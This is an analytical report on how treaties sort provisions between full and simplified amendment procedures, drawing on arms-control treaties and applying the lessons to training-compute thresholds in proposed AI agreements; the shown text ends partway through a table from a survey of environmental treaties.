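# Tiered Amendment Procedures for Definitions and Technical Annexes in Agreements on Emerging Technology

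## What it means to amend a treaty, and why one procedure may not fit every provision

An amendment procedure is the set of rules by which the states in a treaty change its text. Some treaties have none of their own, and others have two or more. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has two. Under *Article I*, each member state undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. An annex lists chemicals in three schedules, which reflect toxicity, past use in warfare and commercial value, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention. Member states must declare what they do with these chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, then visit plants to check the declarations, as the OPCW explains in *To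 exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

Schedules like these have to keep up with chemistry. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed a change to the first schedule, as the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* records. The convention's ban on chemical weapons does not go out of date in the same way, and a state that destroyed its stockpile in return for the ban has good reason to want it hard to loosen. *Article XV* of the convention reflects that difference. One negative vote at a special conference defeats an amendment to the ban, and every state that voted in favour must also ratify it. A change to the schedules can pass without ratification if the treaty's executive council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days.

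### The parts of a treaty

Most multilateral treaties have a title and preamble, a main text, final clauses, a signature block and, where the subject requires them, annexes. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) describes this layout for drafters. The main text, which this report calls the core articles, sets out the treaty's purpose, its basic obligations and the institutions that run it. The final clauses cover procedure, such as how states join, leave and amend the treaty.

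A technical annex holds lists, numbers, methods or detailed definitions, and it normally binds states as firmly as the core articles do. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, provides that its annexes "form an integral part" of it and restricts them to procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. Moving a rule from an article to an annex therefore does not weaken it. The move may not make the rule easier to change either, because the ordinary amendment rules apply to annexes unless the treaty has a special procedure for them.

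"Protocol" often means a further treaty that builds on an earlier one and that states join separately. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, added stricter obligations to the United Nations climate convention of 1992. The word can also mean a long attachment that comes with the treaty itself, such as the protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has its own annexes.

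### The stages of a change

A formal amendment normally goes through proposal, adoption, ratification or acceptance, and entry into force. The 2000 United Nations protocol on children in armed conflict sets out each step. Any party may file a proposal with the UN Secretary-General, who sends it to the other parties and asks whether they want a conference. If at least a third of them say yes within four months, the Secretary-General convenes one, where a majority of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment. It enters into force once the General Assembly has approved it and two thirds of the parties have accepted it.

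Adopting an amendment settles its wording but usually does not bind any state. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes, internationally, its consent to be bound. "Acceptance" and "approval" are other names for much the same act. Many governments need their parliament's agreement before they can ratify, so an amendment that passes easily at a conference can still wait years for enough states to ratify it.

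The depositary is the state or organisation that keeps the original text of a treaty. It receives each state's instrument of ratification, checks that the document is in proper form and tells the parties when enough have arrived for the treaty to enter into force. The UN Secretary-General does this for more than 500 treaties, while three governments share the work for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A depositary must act impartially, and if it disagrees with a state about the depositary's functions, it must put the matter before the other states or the competent body.

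Many treaties require two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment but do not specify whether to count the parties at the time of adoption or the current parties. In those cases, the Secretary-General uses current membership. Suppose a treaty has 90 parties when they adopt an amendment, so 60 must accept it. If membership grows to 120 before the sixtieth acceptance arrives, the amendment needs 80. The United Nations handbook favors clauses that fix the count at the date of adoption, such as the one in the 2002 agreement on the privileges and immunities of the International Criminal Court.

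### The default rules

If a treaty has no amendment procedure, or only part of one, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies what is missing. Its rules on amendment are brief, and the treaty's own provisions override them.

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, and the rules for making a treaty also apply to that agreement. An amendment is therefore legally close to a small new treaty. The states that draw it up adopt it by unanimous consent, or by a two-thirds vote at an international conference. Unless they arrange otherwise, it enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound by it.

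Article 40 covers treaties with many parties. A state that wants to amend the treaty for all parties must notify the others, and each of them has a right to take part in the decision and in any negotiation. Under paragraph 4, the amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it, and that party remains bound by the old text.

Suppose states A, B and C are parties to a treaty. A and B accept an amendment that needs only two acceptances to enter into force, and C refuses it. A and B now apply the new text to each other, but both still apply the old text with C, because under Article 30(4)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the text that two states have in common governs relations between them. If D joins later without expressing a different intention, it is bound by the new text with A and B and by the old text with C.

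When some parties refuse an amendment, the share of treaty relationships left under the old text is larger than the share of parties that refused. Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, suggest thinking of a treaty as a set of commitments between pairs of states. Six parties make 15 pairs. If one party refuses, 5 pairs stay under the old text. If two refuse, 9 do, so a third of the parties can keep most pairs from changing. In general, with *n* parties and *k* refusals, the new text governs only (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)/2 pairs.

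A split of this kind is tolerable for some provisions but makes no sense for others. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adopted an amendment that enlarged its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. It entered into force in November 2002, and under the convention's own amendment clause it bound only the states that had accepted it. Read literally, that clause would have given the committee eighteen members for some states and ten for the rest. The parties avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on everyone. With a limit on a weapon, the problem is less absurd but more serious, because a state gains little security from a stricter limit if its rival is still bound by the looser one.

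Article 41 covers changes that two or more parties want to make only between themselves. They may make such a change if the treaty permits it. If the treaty neither permits nor forbids it, they may do so only if the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Two members of a weapons ban, for example, could hardly use this article to allow each other the weapon. Whether or not the treaty expressly permits the change, the parties making it must normally notify the others.

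These defaults are less strict than the older practice. Anthony Aust's textbook chapter *Amendment* recounts that before the Second World War a change usually required unanimity. Because unanimity was so hard to get, states began to let amendments take effect among the states that accepted them, which resulted in two versions of the same treaty.

### Four kinds of change

Treaties and lawyers use the vocabulary loosely, and "amendment", "revision" and "modification" often stand for the same thing. It helps to keep four terms apart:

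- An amendment changes a treaty by its full procedure, usually with ratification by states.
- A simplified change alters an annex or protocol by a lighter procedure, without new ratification.
- An adjustment, a term from the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer, changes the control levels or dates for substances already on that treaty's lists.
- An interpretation settles what the existing words mean and leaves the text alone.

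The limits of interpretation are the least certain. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account what the parties have since agreed about its meaning. Such agreements can shift the meaning of the original words somewhat, but not as far as the parties like. The International Court of Justice held in 1950 that its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

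### Consent against adaptability

The international lawyer Christina Binder, in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, describes treaties as tending to "freeze" law at the moment of their adoption. States want much of this stability. In an arms agreement, a government may scrap weapons or open factories to inspectors in exchange for promises from others. If a majority can rewrite those promises later, the government may end up with a bargain it would have rejected, and it cannot easily take back what it has already given. Because governments can foresee this, some will insist on a veto and others may not join at all. A rule that makes amendment too easy can therefore reduce a treaty's membership before anyone has used the rule.

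A fast amendment procedure can also bypass a country's legislature, even when its government agrees to the change. Binder observes that in the climate regime, where the parties develop their obligations at annual conferences, responsibility has moved from parliaments to governments. A parliament approves the original treaty but generally has no vote on what ministers and diplomats later agree at the conferences.

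Difficult amendment procedures cause problems of their own, which build up slowly. A treaty may have 190 parties and no end date. Aust's chapter points out that a long life makes amendment more likely to be necessary, while with so many parties, bringing an amendment into force can be as difficult as concluding the treaty was. Even two parties can fail to agree. Hungary and Slovakia disagreed over a 1977 treaty on dams on the Danube, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice found both in breach and told them to negotiate a solution in keeping with the treaty's purpose. More than 25 years later they had not found one, and the case was still pending.

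The obvious compromise is to let unwilling states stay out of an amendment. Bélanger and Morin, who surveyed 491 amendment procedures in environmental treaties, treat this option as a third quantity alongside control and adaptability. A procedure can be easy to use and still protect a minority if the minority may keep the old text. But this protects consent by giving up uniformity, as with the pairs of states above. Opting out therefore suits a schedule of local standards better than a rule that only works if all the main powers follow it.

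A single amendment procedure suits a whole treaty only if all its provisions are alike. It is better to choose a procedure for each provision by asking how much harm a wrong change would do and how soon a change will be needed. The choice is easy for the ban on chemical weapons, because a wrong change would be very harmful and the need for any change is remote. It is also easy for the layout of a declaration form, for the opposite reasons. The choice is hard for provisions that may need changing soon but could do great damage if changed badly.

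### Why definitions are difficult

Definitions are often hard cases because they determine what a treaty prohibits, even though they look like technical details that a negotiator would leave to experts and put in an annex. Changing a definition can undo a ban without changing the article that contains the ban.

Changing a definition can narrow a treaty's obligation without changing the article that states it. The chemical weapons treaty defines a chemical weapon in Article II, one of its core articles. As WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, the definition covers any chemical intended for weapons purposes, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule. Chlorine is not on a schedule, but industry uses it all over the world and attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years. If the parties redefined a chemical weapon as a substance on the schedules, an attack with chlorine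 would no longer breach Article I, even though the wording of that article, including "never under any circumstances", would be the same.

The drafters seem to have understood the danger in the annexes as well. They allowed the quick procedure for most of the administrative and technical detail there, but not for the definitions that relate exclusively to challenge inspections, which one state has the right to demand at short notice anywhere on another's territory. A small change to the definition of a site or a perimeter could greatly weaken that right.

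A number can determine what a rule covers, just as a definition can. In AI policy, the main example is the training-compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold above which developers would face more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) found four published proposals for international agreements that would prohibit training above a set threshold, with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

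The highest of those limits is a thousand times the lowest, so two treaties with identical core articles, each banning training "above the threshold in the annex", could forbid very different things. This is a strong reason to protect the number as carefully as the ban. But more efficient algorithms keep reducing the compute that a capable model needs, a problem that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises with any fixed threshold. If only a round of ratifications can change the number, it may be obsolete before the round is over.

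## How treaties decide which provisions may be changed quickly

A treaty that has both a full amendment procedure and a simplified one needs a rule for assigning each proposed change to one or the other. Such a rule is a sorting test. Treaties use three main kinds, often in combination:

- Under a location test, what matters is where the provision is. Everything in a named annex can change by the simplified procedure, however important the change.
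- Under a nature test, what matters is the kind of change. The usual wording reserves the simplified procedure for matters of "an administrative or technical nature".
- Under an effect test, what matters is the result. The simplified procedure is open only to changes that leave the parties' "substantive rights or obligations" as they were.

### Location, nature and effect

Under the 1946 whaling convention, whether a provision can be changed quickly depends almost entirely on where it appears in the treaty, so nobody has to decide whether a catch limit, for example, is technical. In a case between Australia and Japan, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) noted that the convention's articles contain no substantive rules on conserving whale stocks or managing the whaling industry. Those rules are in a Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend, and an amendment binds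 every party that does not object to it.

Disputes still arise, but they concern the commission's powers. William Burke argued in 1998 that the commission acted illegally when it designated the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, because the sanctuary was unnecessary and had no basis in scientific findings. A legal opinion from Lewis & Clark College defends the commission's authority to make rules purely for conservation and welfare, but does not address whether the sanctuary was necessary or based on scientific findings.

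The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), like the Rotterdam Convention, restricts its annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. Its *Article 10*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), also delays any annex change that involves an amendment to the convention or a protocol until that amendment enters into force.

New START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, sorted changes to its protocol by their effect. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, hosted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the two governments could change the protocol through their treaty commission, without a formal amendment, if substantive rights and obligations stayed the same. The protocol held 90 definitions. One classed any bomber with a range above 8,000 kilometres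 as a "heavy bomber", and heavy bombers with nuclear arms counted toward the treaty's limits. Correcting a misprint in that definition would not have needed a full amendment, but raising the range figure would have, even though the figure was in the protocol, because the change could have taken aircraft out of the count.

### How the chemical weapons and test ban treaties combine the tests

At first, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose which provisions could be changed quickly only by their location in the treaty. According to de Guttry's *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (1991), the draft of August 1991 allowed the simplified procedure only for the schedules of chemicals and the guidelines for listing them. De Guttry argued for a second procedure because strictly technical rules had to keep pace with chemical research to avoid gaps in the treaty.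 The final Article XV allows the simplified procedure for most of the annexes, subject to conditions in paragraph 4. Article VII(7) of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (reproduced by the Centre for International Law in Singapore) has much the same structure, and Article IV of that treaty settles in advance whether some changes qualify.

| Simplified procedure | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
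|---|---|---|
| Always | Annex on Chemicals (the schedules and the guidelines for listing) | Number of stations for each monitoring technology, and details of particular stations, if the states directly affected agree |
| Only if the change is administrative or technical | Most other annex provisions | Other protocol provisions on monitoring and confidence-building |
| Never | Core articles; challenge-inspection rules and the definitions that relate exclusively to them; Sections A and C of the Confidentiality Annex | Core articles; on-site inspection rules; addition or removal of a monitoring technology |

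Every change to the Annex on Chemicals goes through the simplified procedure, so a state cannot insist on ratification by arguing that a particular listing is political. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty supports this reading and treats all such changes as administrative or technical. The procedure also applies to the guidelines, so the standard for listing a chemical is as easy to change as the list. The risk is limited because Article II defines a chemical weapon by its intended use, not by whether it is listed. A bad listing decision mainly affects what states must declare and open to inspectors.

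The provisions that can never be changed through the simplified procedure concern intrusive inspections and the secrets they might expose. Part X of the Verification Annex sets out how a challenge inspection works and mostly serves the state that requests one. Section C of the Confidentiality Annex serves the inspected state by protecting sensitive installations and confidential data while inspectors are on site. Section A contains the general principles of confidentiality. A quick change to Part X or Section C could upset the balance that governments accepted when they joined.

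The protection for definitions covers only those that relate "exclusively" to challenge inspections. Among the 26 definitions in Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, "observer", "requesting State Party" and "requested perimeter" clearly qualify, since they have no use outside a challenge inspection. "Approved equipment" and "inspection site" do not, because they also apply to routine inspections. Yet a narrower definition of approved equipment would limit what inspectors could bring to a challenge inspection. "Declared perimeter" is harder to classify. It is part of the definition of a perimeter in a challenge inspection, but it means the boundary of a facility that a state has declared under the treaty's ordinary reporting rules. For terms that also apply outside challenge inspections, the only safeguard is the condition that a change relate "only" to administrative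 or technical matters.

The test ban treaty avoids that problem by excluding the entire part of its protocol that governs on-site inspections from the simplified procedure. The parts on monitoring and confidence-building measures can be changed quickly. According to a US analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), so can two annexes that list the monitoring stations and the parameters for screening the events those stations detect.

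Article IV(24) of the test ban treaty then classifies particular changes in advance. Changes to the number of stations for a given technology, or to a station's name, type or location, count as administrative or technical. Adding or deleting a technology requires a full amendment under Article IV(23). These rules should prevent many arguments, but they would allow the infrasound network to be cut from 60 stations to one without a full amendment, which would be required only to close the last station. The gap is a warning to drafters, but it is unlikely to be abused because the states directly affected would have to agree to the reduction and any other state could object.

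### Who applies the test

In both treaties, the executive council first decides whether a proposal qualifies for the simplified procedure and then whether to recommend it. A state may object that the change is unwise or that it is not administrative or technical. Either objection sends the whole matter to the conference of the parties. As the US analysis on the FAS website explains for the test ban treaty, the conference decides both questions by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the states present and voting, and its decision binds the states that lost.

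The conference therefore has a stake in how a change is classified. Suppose 150 states vote on a disputed change, with 100 in favour and 50 against. The change would fail as an amendment, because one negative vote would defeat it. But the same 100 states can classify the change as technical and adopt it. Any majority large enough to adopt a technical change is also large enough to classify a change as technical, so at this stage the nature test restrains the conference only as far as its members choose to respect it.

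The negotiators' own 1991 draft contained a better model. A simple majority could decide procedural questions, while substantive ones needed consensus or a two-thirds majority. If there was doubt about which kind a question was, it counted as substantive unless two thirds decided otherwise. Classifying a disputed question as procedural therefore took more votes than deciding it, so a bare majority could not give itself the easier rule. De Guttry objected that this would make decisions "very difficult indeed"; the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America lets a simple majority settle the same kind of doubt. The objection is fair for routine business but less persuasive where classification takes away a state's veto. In those cases, a treaty could reasonably require more votes to call a change technical than to adopt it.

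Outside review offers an outvoted state little help. Under both treaties, the council and the conference can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes it, but a state that lost the vote cannot request one on its own. Such opinions are non-binding, according to the US analysis of the chemical weapons treaty. The test ban treaty also lets the parties to a dispute go to the court, but only by mutual consent.

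In a two-party treaty such as New START, neither party can outvote the other, but legislators might lose their say if a change is too readily classified as not substantive. A full amendment to New START had to be ratified, while a change made through the treaty's commission did not, so both governments could avoid ratification by agreeing that a change was not substantive.

Members of the chemical weapons treaty interpreted "technical" broadly when they classified one important change. The Verification Annex originally gave states until April 2003 to convert former chemical weapons factories to peaceful use. Libya joined after that date and wanted to make medicines at its former weapons plant at Rabta. In October 2004 the executive council recommended a new paragraph that gave late joiners their own deadline, and it was in force by the end of January 2005, as the OPCW reported in *Technical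 Change to Chemical Weapons Convention Enters into Force* (2005).

The Libyan change dealt with a date in an annex, but it let Libya, and any state that joined later, ask to keep a plant that it would otherwise have had to destroy. A test based on effect would probably have required a full amendment. Some governments evidently thought the change was more than technical. The American ambassador to the OPCW, Javits, reported in a cable, *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), that Russia held out until late in the session and that India and Pakistan had concerns about the proposal's format and scope. Germany warned that it might have to object to give its parliament time to consider the change. The change went through, apparently without an objection. States that want a result can evidently agree to call it technical, but the case gives little guidance for a change that some of them oppose.

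### A worked example: cutting a threshold to a tenth

The Verification Annex sets the quantities above which a declared chemical plant is open to routine inspection. For most chemicals in part A of Schedule 2, the threshold is one tonne a year, according to the treaty text on the FAS website. If a state's proposal to cut it to 100 kilograms were adopted, a declared site that uses 300 kilograms a year would become open to routine inspection.

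A test based on location gives a clear answer, but the answer depends on how the drafters arranged the text. If the treaty allowed simplified changes to every annex, the cut to the inspection thresholds would qualify. Under Article XV(4), however, only changes to the Annex on Chemicals qualify automatically. The thresholds are in the Verification Annex, so the cut would have to pass the nature test.

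Both sides have respectable arguments about whether the proposal passes the nature test. It replaces one figure with another, chemists would probably supply the reasons for it, and the wording of the duty to accept inspections stays the same. But it would also expose more companies to inspection and cost the OPCW more money. The word "only" in Article XV(4) supports the objectors, because a change with a technical reason and a political consequence does not relate only to technical matters. On a reading that strict, however, hardly any useful change would qualify.

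The cut is substantive if judged by its effect. A government that could previously have kept routine inspectors out of the 300-kilogram site would now have to let them in, even if, as a supporter might argue, the obligation is the same and merely applies to more sites. An increase from one tonne to ten would also be substantive by this test, because although no state would take on a new burden, all of them would lose the assurance that came from inspecting the smaller plants.

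| Sorting test | Can the cut take the simplified procedure? |
|---|---|
| Location | Yes, if the treaty opens the annex that holds the threshold to simplified changes |
| Nature | Arguable: technical in form, with political consequences |
| Effect | No: it extends the duty to accept inspections |

The chemical weapons treaty already allows a larger change than this without any argument about classification. Sites that produce more than 200 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year are open to routine inspection. If the chemical is moved to part B of Schedule 2, the threshold falls to 10 tonnes and also applies to processing and consumption. Because the move changes the Annex on Chemicals, it automatically follows the simplified procedure.

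A training-compute threshold would cause the same disagreement. Cutting it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP changes one digit in an annex, but it could extend the treaty to developers who had never come near the old limit. If negotiators want to be able to change the threshold quickly, they should say so in the text, because parties could call the change either "technical" or "substantive".

### Whether anyone can separate the technical from the political

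A sceptic can extend the worked example to argue that the distinction is empty. Every threshold, list and inspection method burdens someone, so experts who choose between two figures are choosing who will carry that burden. On this view, states label changes "technical" when they already support them, a description that fits the Libyan case rather well.

Some changes are plainly minor, even if the boundary between minor and substantive changes is fuzzy. The chemical weapons treaty requires 30 days' notice before one state transfers a Schedule 1 chemical to another. Saxitoxin, a toxin on that schedule, also has medical uses. A change that took effect in October 1999 lets states give notice at the time of transfer for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin if the purpose is medical or diagnostic, according to the text on the FAS website. This altered a legal duty, and an OPCW note from 2000 reports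 that several states were amending their laws to match, but it is hard to see what security interest the change could have harmed.

Lists of protected provisions help because they spare states from debating whether the most dangerous changes are technical. For example, the treaty excludes a new rule for challenge inspections from the simplified procedure whether or not the rule is technical. Advance rulings, like those for the test ban treaty's monitoring stations, also settle the question for changes that states expect to need often. States then have to apply the phrase "administrative or technical" only to the remaining changes.

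Drafters must choose which provisions to protect before they know which ones will matter, and a state can sometimes weaken a protected rule by changing an unprotected one, as with the definition of approved equipment. The ozone convention's rule against amending the treaty through an annex is a useful second defence. The rule that determines which provisions are protected also needs protection. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties both put this rule in a core article, so a majority cannot use the simplified procedure to shorten the protected list and then change the provisions removed from it.

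## Amending the core articles: vetoes, ratification and how often they succeed

The core articles of a treaty, and any annex provisions its drafters excluded from the simplified procedure, can change only by full amendment. No amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has passed through the full procedure. The changes on saxitoxin and on Libya's factory both used the simplified procedure.

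### From proposal to entry into force

Under paragraphs 1 to 3 of *Article XV Amendments*, any party to the chemical weapons treaty may propose an amendment by sending the text to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff and circulates it to all the parties. If at least a third of them reply within 30 days that they support further consideration, the parties meet in an Amendment Conference, the only body that may consider the proposal. The conference normally follows a regular session of the parties and cannot open until 60 days after the Director-General circulated the text.

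The amendment passes if a majority of all the parties vote for it and none votes against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify or accept it. The amendment enters into force for all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away, thirty days after the last of these states has done so.

Article VII of the test ban treaty sets out nearly the same steps in paragraphs 2 to 6. The main difference is that a majority of the parties, rather than a third, must support holding a conference. According to the US analysis on the FAS website, the treaty's regular, special and review conferences cannot consider amendments.

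Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the test ban treaty in July 2026, as CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) records. With 179 parties, 90 would have to ask for an amendment conference, compared with 60 under the rule in the chemical weapons treaty. An amendment would then need 90 votes in favour and none against. It could pass even if the other 89 parties did not attend, but a single vote against would block it even if the other 178 voted for it.

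These numbers are hypothetical because the test ban treaty is not in force and nobody has had occasion to use Article VII. Forty-four listed states must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026), an explainer from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists the United States, Russia and China among the nuclear-armed states that refuse to ratify.

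The fixed waiting periods total only 90 days, with 60 before the conference and 30 after the last ratification. Neither treaty sets a deadline for ratifying, so almost all the delay in a full amendment would come from waiting for states to ratify it.

### Two chances to block

A state can stop an amendment by voting against it, or by voting in favour and then failing to ratify it. The US analysis on the FAS website gives two reasons for this design. First, governments can block a change at the conference and their legislatures can block it afterwards, but states that took no part in the vote cannot delay it by being slow to ratify. Second, the drafters wanted to avoid a "two-tiered" regime, in which an amendment binds some parties and not others. The default rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would produce such a regime whenever some parties refused an amendment.

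The drawback of this uniformity is that an amendment can bind a state that never accepted it. A state that abstains or misses the conference has no later chance to object, and neither does its legislature. A government that favors an amendment but expects domestic opposition could therefore abstain, wait for the others to ratify, and take on the new obligation without asking its legislature, which largely defeats the aim of giving legislatures a veto. A legislature could prevent this only by telling its government in advance how to vote.

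The rule can also make support counterproductive, because each "yes" vote adds a ratification that the amendment needs. Suppose that each state voting "yes" independently has a 99 percent chance of ratifying within ten years. If 90 states vote in favour, the chance that all ratify in time is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 percent. If all 179 do, it is about 17 percent. This calculation ignores the pressure that a wide vote would put on states that are slow to ratify. Still, a state that supports an amendment but has a slow parliament may help it most by abstaining.

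The difficulty of amendment helped to close a deal in the test ban negotiations. China wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation, and all the non-nuclear states opposed this. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* follows the dispute through several drafts. Iran suggested that four fifths of the parties could permit such an explosion in exceptional circumstances. China later proposed a separate article that would have let a review conference permit them by consensus. Everyone eventually accepted a formula from Canada, which went into the article on reviewing the treaty.

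Under Canada's formula, any party may ask a review conference to consider peaceful explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it recommends an amendment that must "preclude any military benefits". An Amendment Conference must then approve the amendment with no votes against, and the explosions remain illegal until it is ratified. This let China keep the right to raise the matter while its opponents could still veto any change. The Acronym Institute considers the chance of such an amendment too remote to justify any research in weapons laboratories.

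### Vetoes for named states

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. Only its three original parties, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, can veto amendments. Under the text printed in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, a majority of the parties, including all three original ones, must vote for an amendment, and then a majority that again includes all three must ratify it. The amendment then binds every party, including any that voted against it.

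The treaty also lets a third of the parties force a conference. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a network of legislators called Parliamentarians for Global Action persuaded six states to propose an amendment in August 1988. It would have extended the ban to underground tests, making the treaty comprehensive. The campaigners spent the next two years gathering the support of a third of the parties, and the conference met in New York in January 1991.

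The United Kingdom and the United States had made clear that they would block any ban on underground tests, so the ban's supporters instead proposed that the conference's president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, keep the matter on the diplomatic agenda and perhaps reconvene the conference later. The proposal passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions. The British and Americans voted against it, but their vetoes did not apply because the decision was procedural. The following month a British minister, Lord Reay, described the result in Hansard (1991) as a mandate for consultations "with a view to resuming the work of the conference".

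The parties never adopted the amendment. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, wrote the comprehensive ban as a new treaty instead. UNIDIR says the 1991 conference gave Alatas and other non-aligned diplomats useful leverage, but it credits the testing moratoria of 1991 and 1992 with really opening the way to the new treaty. The Soviet Union and France each declared a moratorium, and the US Congress imposed another against President Bush's wishes. The amendment clause let a minority force a debate, but the states with vetoes gave way only after their domestic politics changed.

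The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later required a majority of parties to call an amendment conference. The 1991 New York conference may not explain this higher threshold, since the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished their work in 1992 and required only a third.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives a veto to many more states. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority vote of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The board has 35 seats, so more than 30 governments can each block a change. These states must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect. Unlike the other three treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty applies an amendment only to the parties that ratify it.

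| Treaty | Support needed for a conference | Who can veto | Ratifications needed | Whom the amendment binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One third of parties | Any party | All parties that voted yes | All parties |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Majority of parties | Any party | All parties that voted yes | All parties |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | One third of parties | The three original parties | A majority, including the three | All parties |
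| Non-Proliferation Treaty | One third of parties | The five nuclear-weapon states and parties on the IAEA board | A majority, including all of these | Parties that ratify |

### Review conferences in place of amendment

The parties have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They meet every five years to review it, and when they agree, they adopt a final document that can restate the obligations, record a shared reading of them or set out further steps. The conferences of 1995, 2000 and 2010 took decisions by consensus, as Kimball notes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026). A final document does not change the treaty's text, and no parliament has to ratify it.

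Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how poorly a review conference's statements can substitute for an amendment. The article promises non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them. According to the Acronym Institute, no non-nuclear state has ever asked for such an explosion. In 1995 a committee of the review conference recorded that the benefits had not materialised. But the conference failed to agree on a final report, which weakened the committee's finding, and China went on citing Article V in the test ban talks, an argument that an amendment deleting the article would have ended.

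Review conferences have since become harder to use, and the 2015, 2022 and 2026 meetings all ended without an agreed document. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace each failure to a dispute involving very few states. The United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme that Iran would not accept, and the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft to the parties.

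States that find formal amendment too hard can turn to a review conference, which avoids ratification. But a review conference works by consensus, so any of the treaty's 191 parties can block an outcome, whereas only about 30 can veto a formal amendment. In 2026, the parties could not agree even on improving the review process. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on that subject separately, and Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

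According to the same account, the first draft in 2026 referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to measures against the risks that emerging technologies add to them. By the fourth revision, both references were gone, and the text mentioned only discussions of such technologies' risks and benefits. Adopting that revision would have added little more to the 1968 treaty than a promise to discuss the subject, but the parties adopted nothing. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's obligations remain in force.

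The most important change to the Non-Proliferation Treaty so far, its indefinite extension in May 1995, required no amendment, new ratifications or agreed final document. The treaty's drafters could not agree to make it permanent, so Article X provided that, 25 years after entry into force, a majority of the parties would decide how long it should continue. Drafters who can foresee a question can schedule a decision on it and set an easier rule for that decision alone.

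### A survey of 691 environmental treaties

Four arms treaties are too few to show how amendment rules usually perform, but environmental treaties offer many more cases. Bélanger and Morin, writing in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, examined 691 of them, signed between 1857 and 2015, and found amendment provisions in 335, a little under half. The others rely on the default rules. Some treaties have more than one amendment procedure, so the 335 contain 491 in total, of which 163 apply only to annexes.

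Every procedure must specify how states adopt an amendment, when it enters into force and which states it binds. Bélanger and Morin counted 124 possible combinations of rules on these points and found 52 in use. They grouped these into four types, which differ mainly in whether one state can block a change for everyone and whether an unwilling state can remain bound by the old text.

| Type | Can one state stop the change for everyone? | Can an unwilling state keep the old text? | Share of procedures | Mean amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
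|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Yes | Only by blocking the change for all | About a third | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Yes, when the parties adopt it | Yes | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | No | Yes | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
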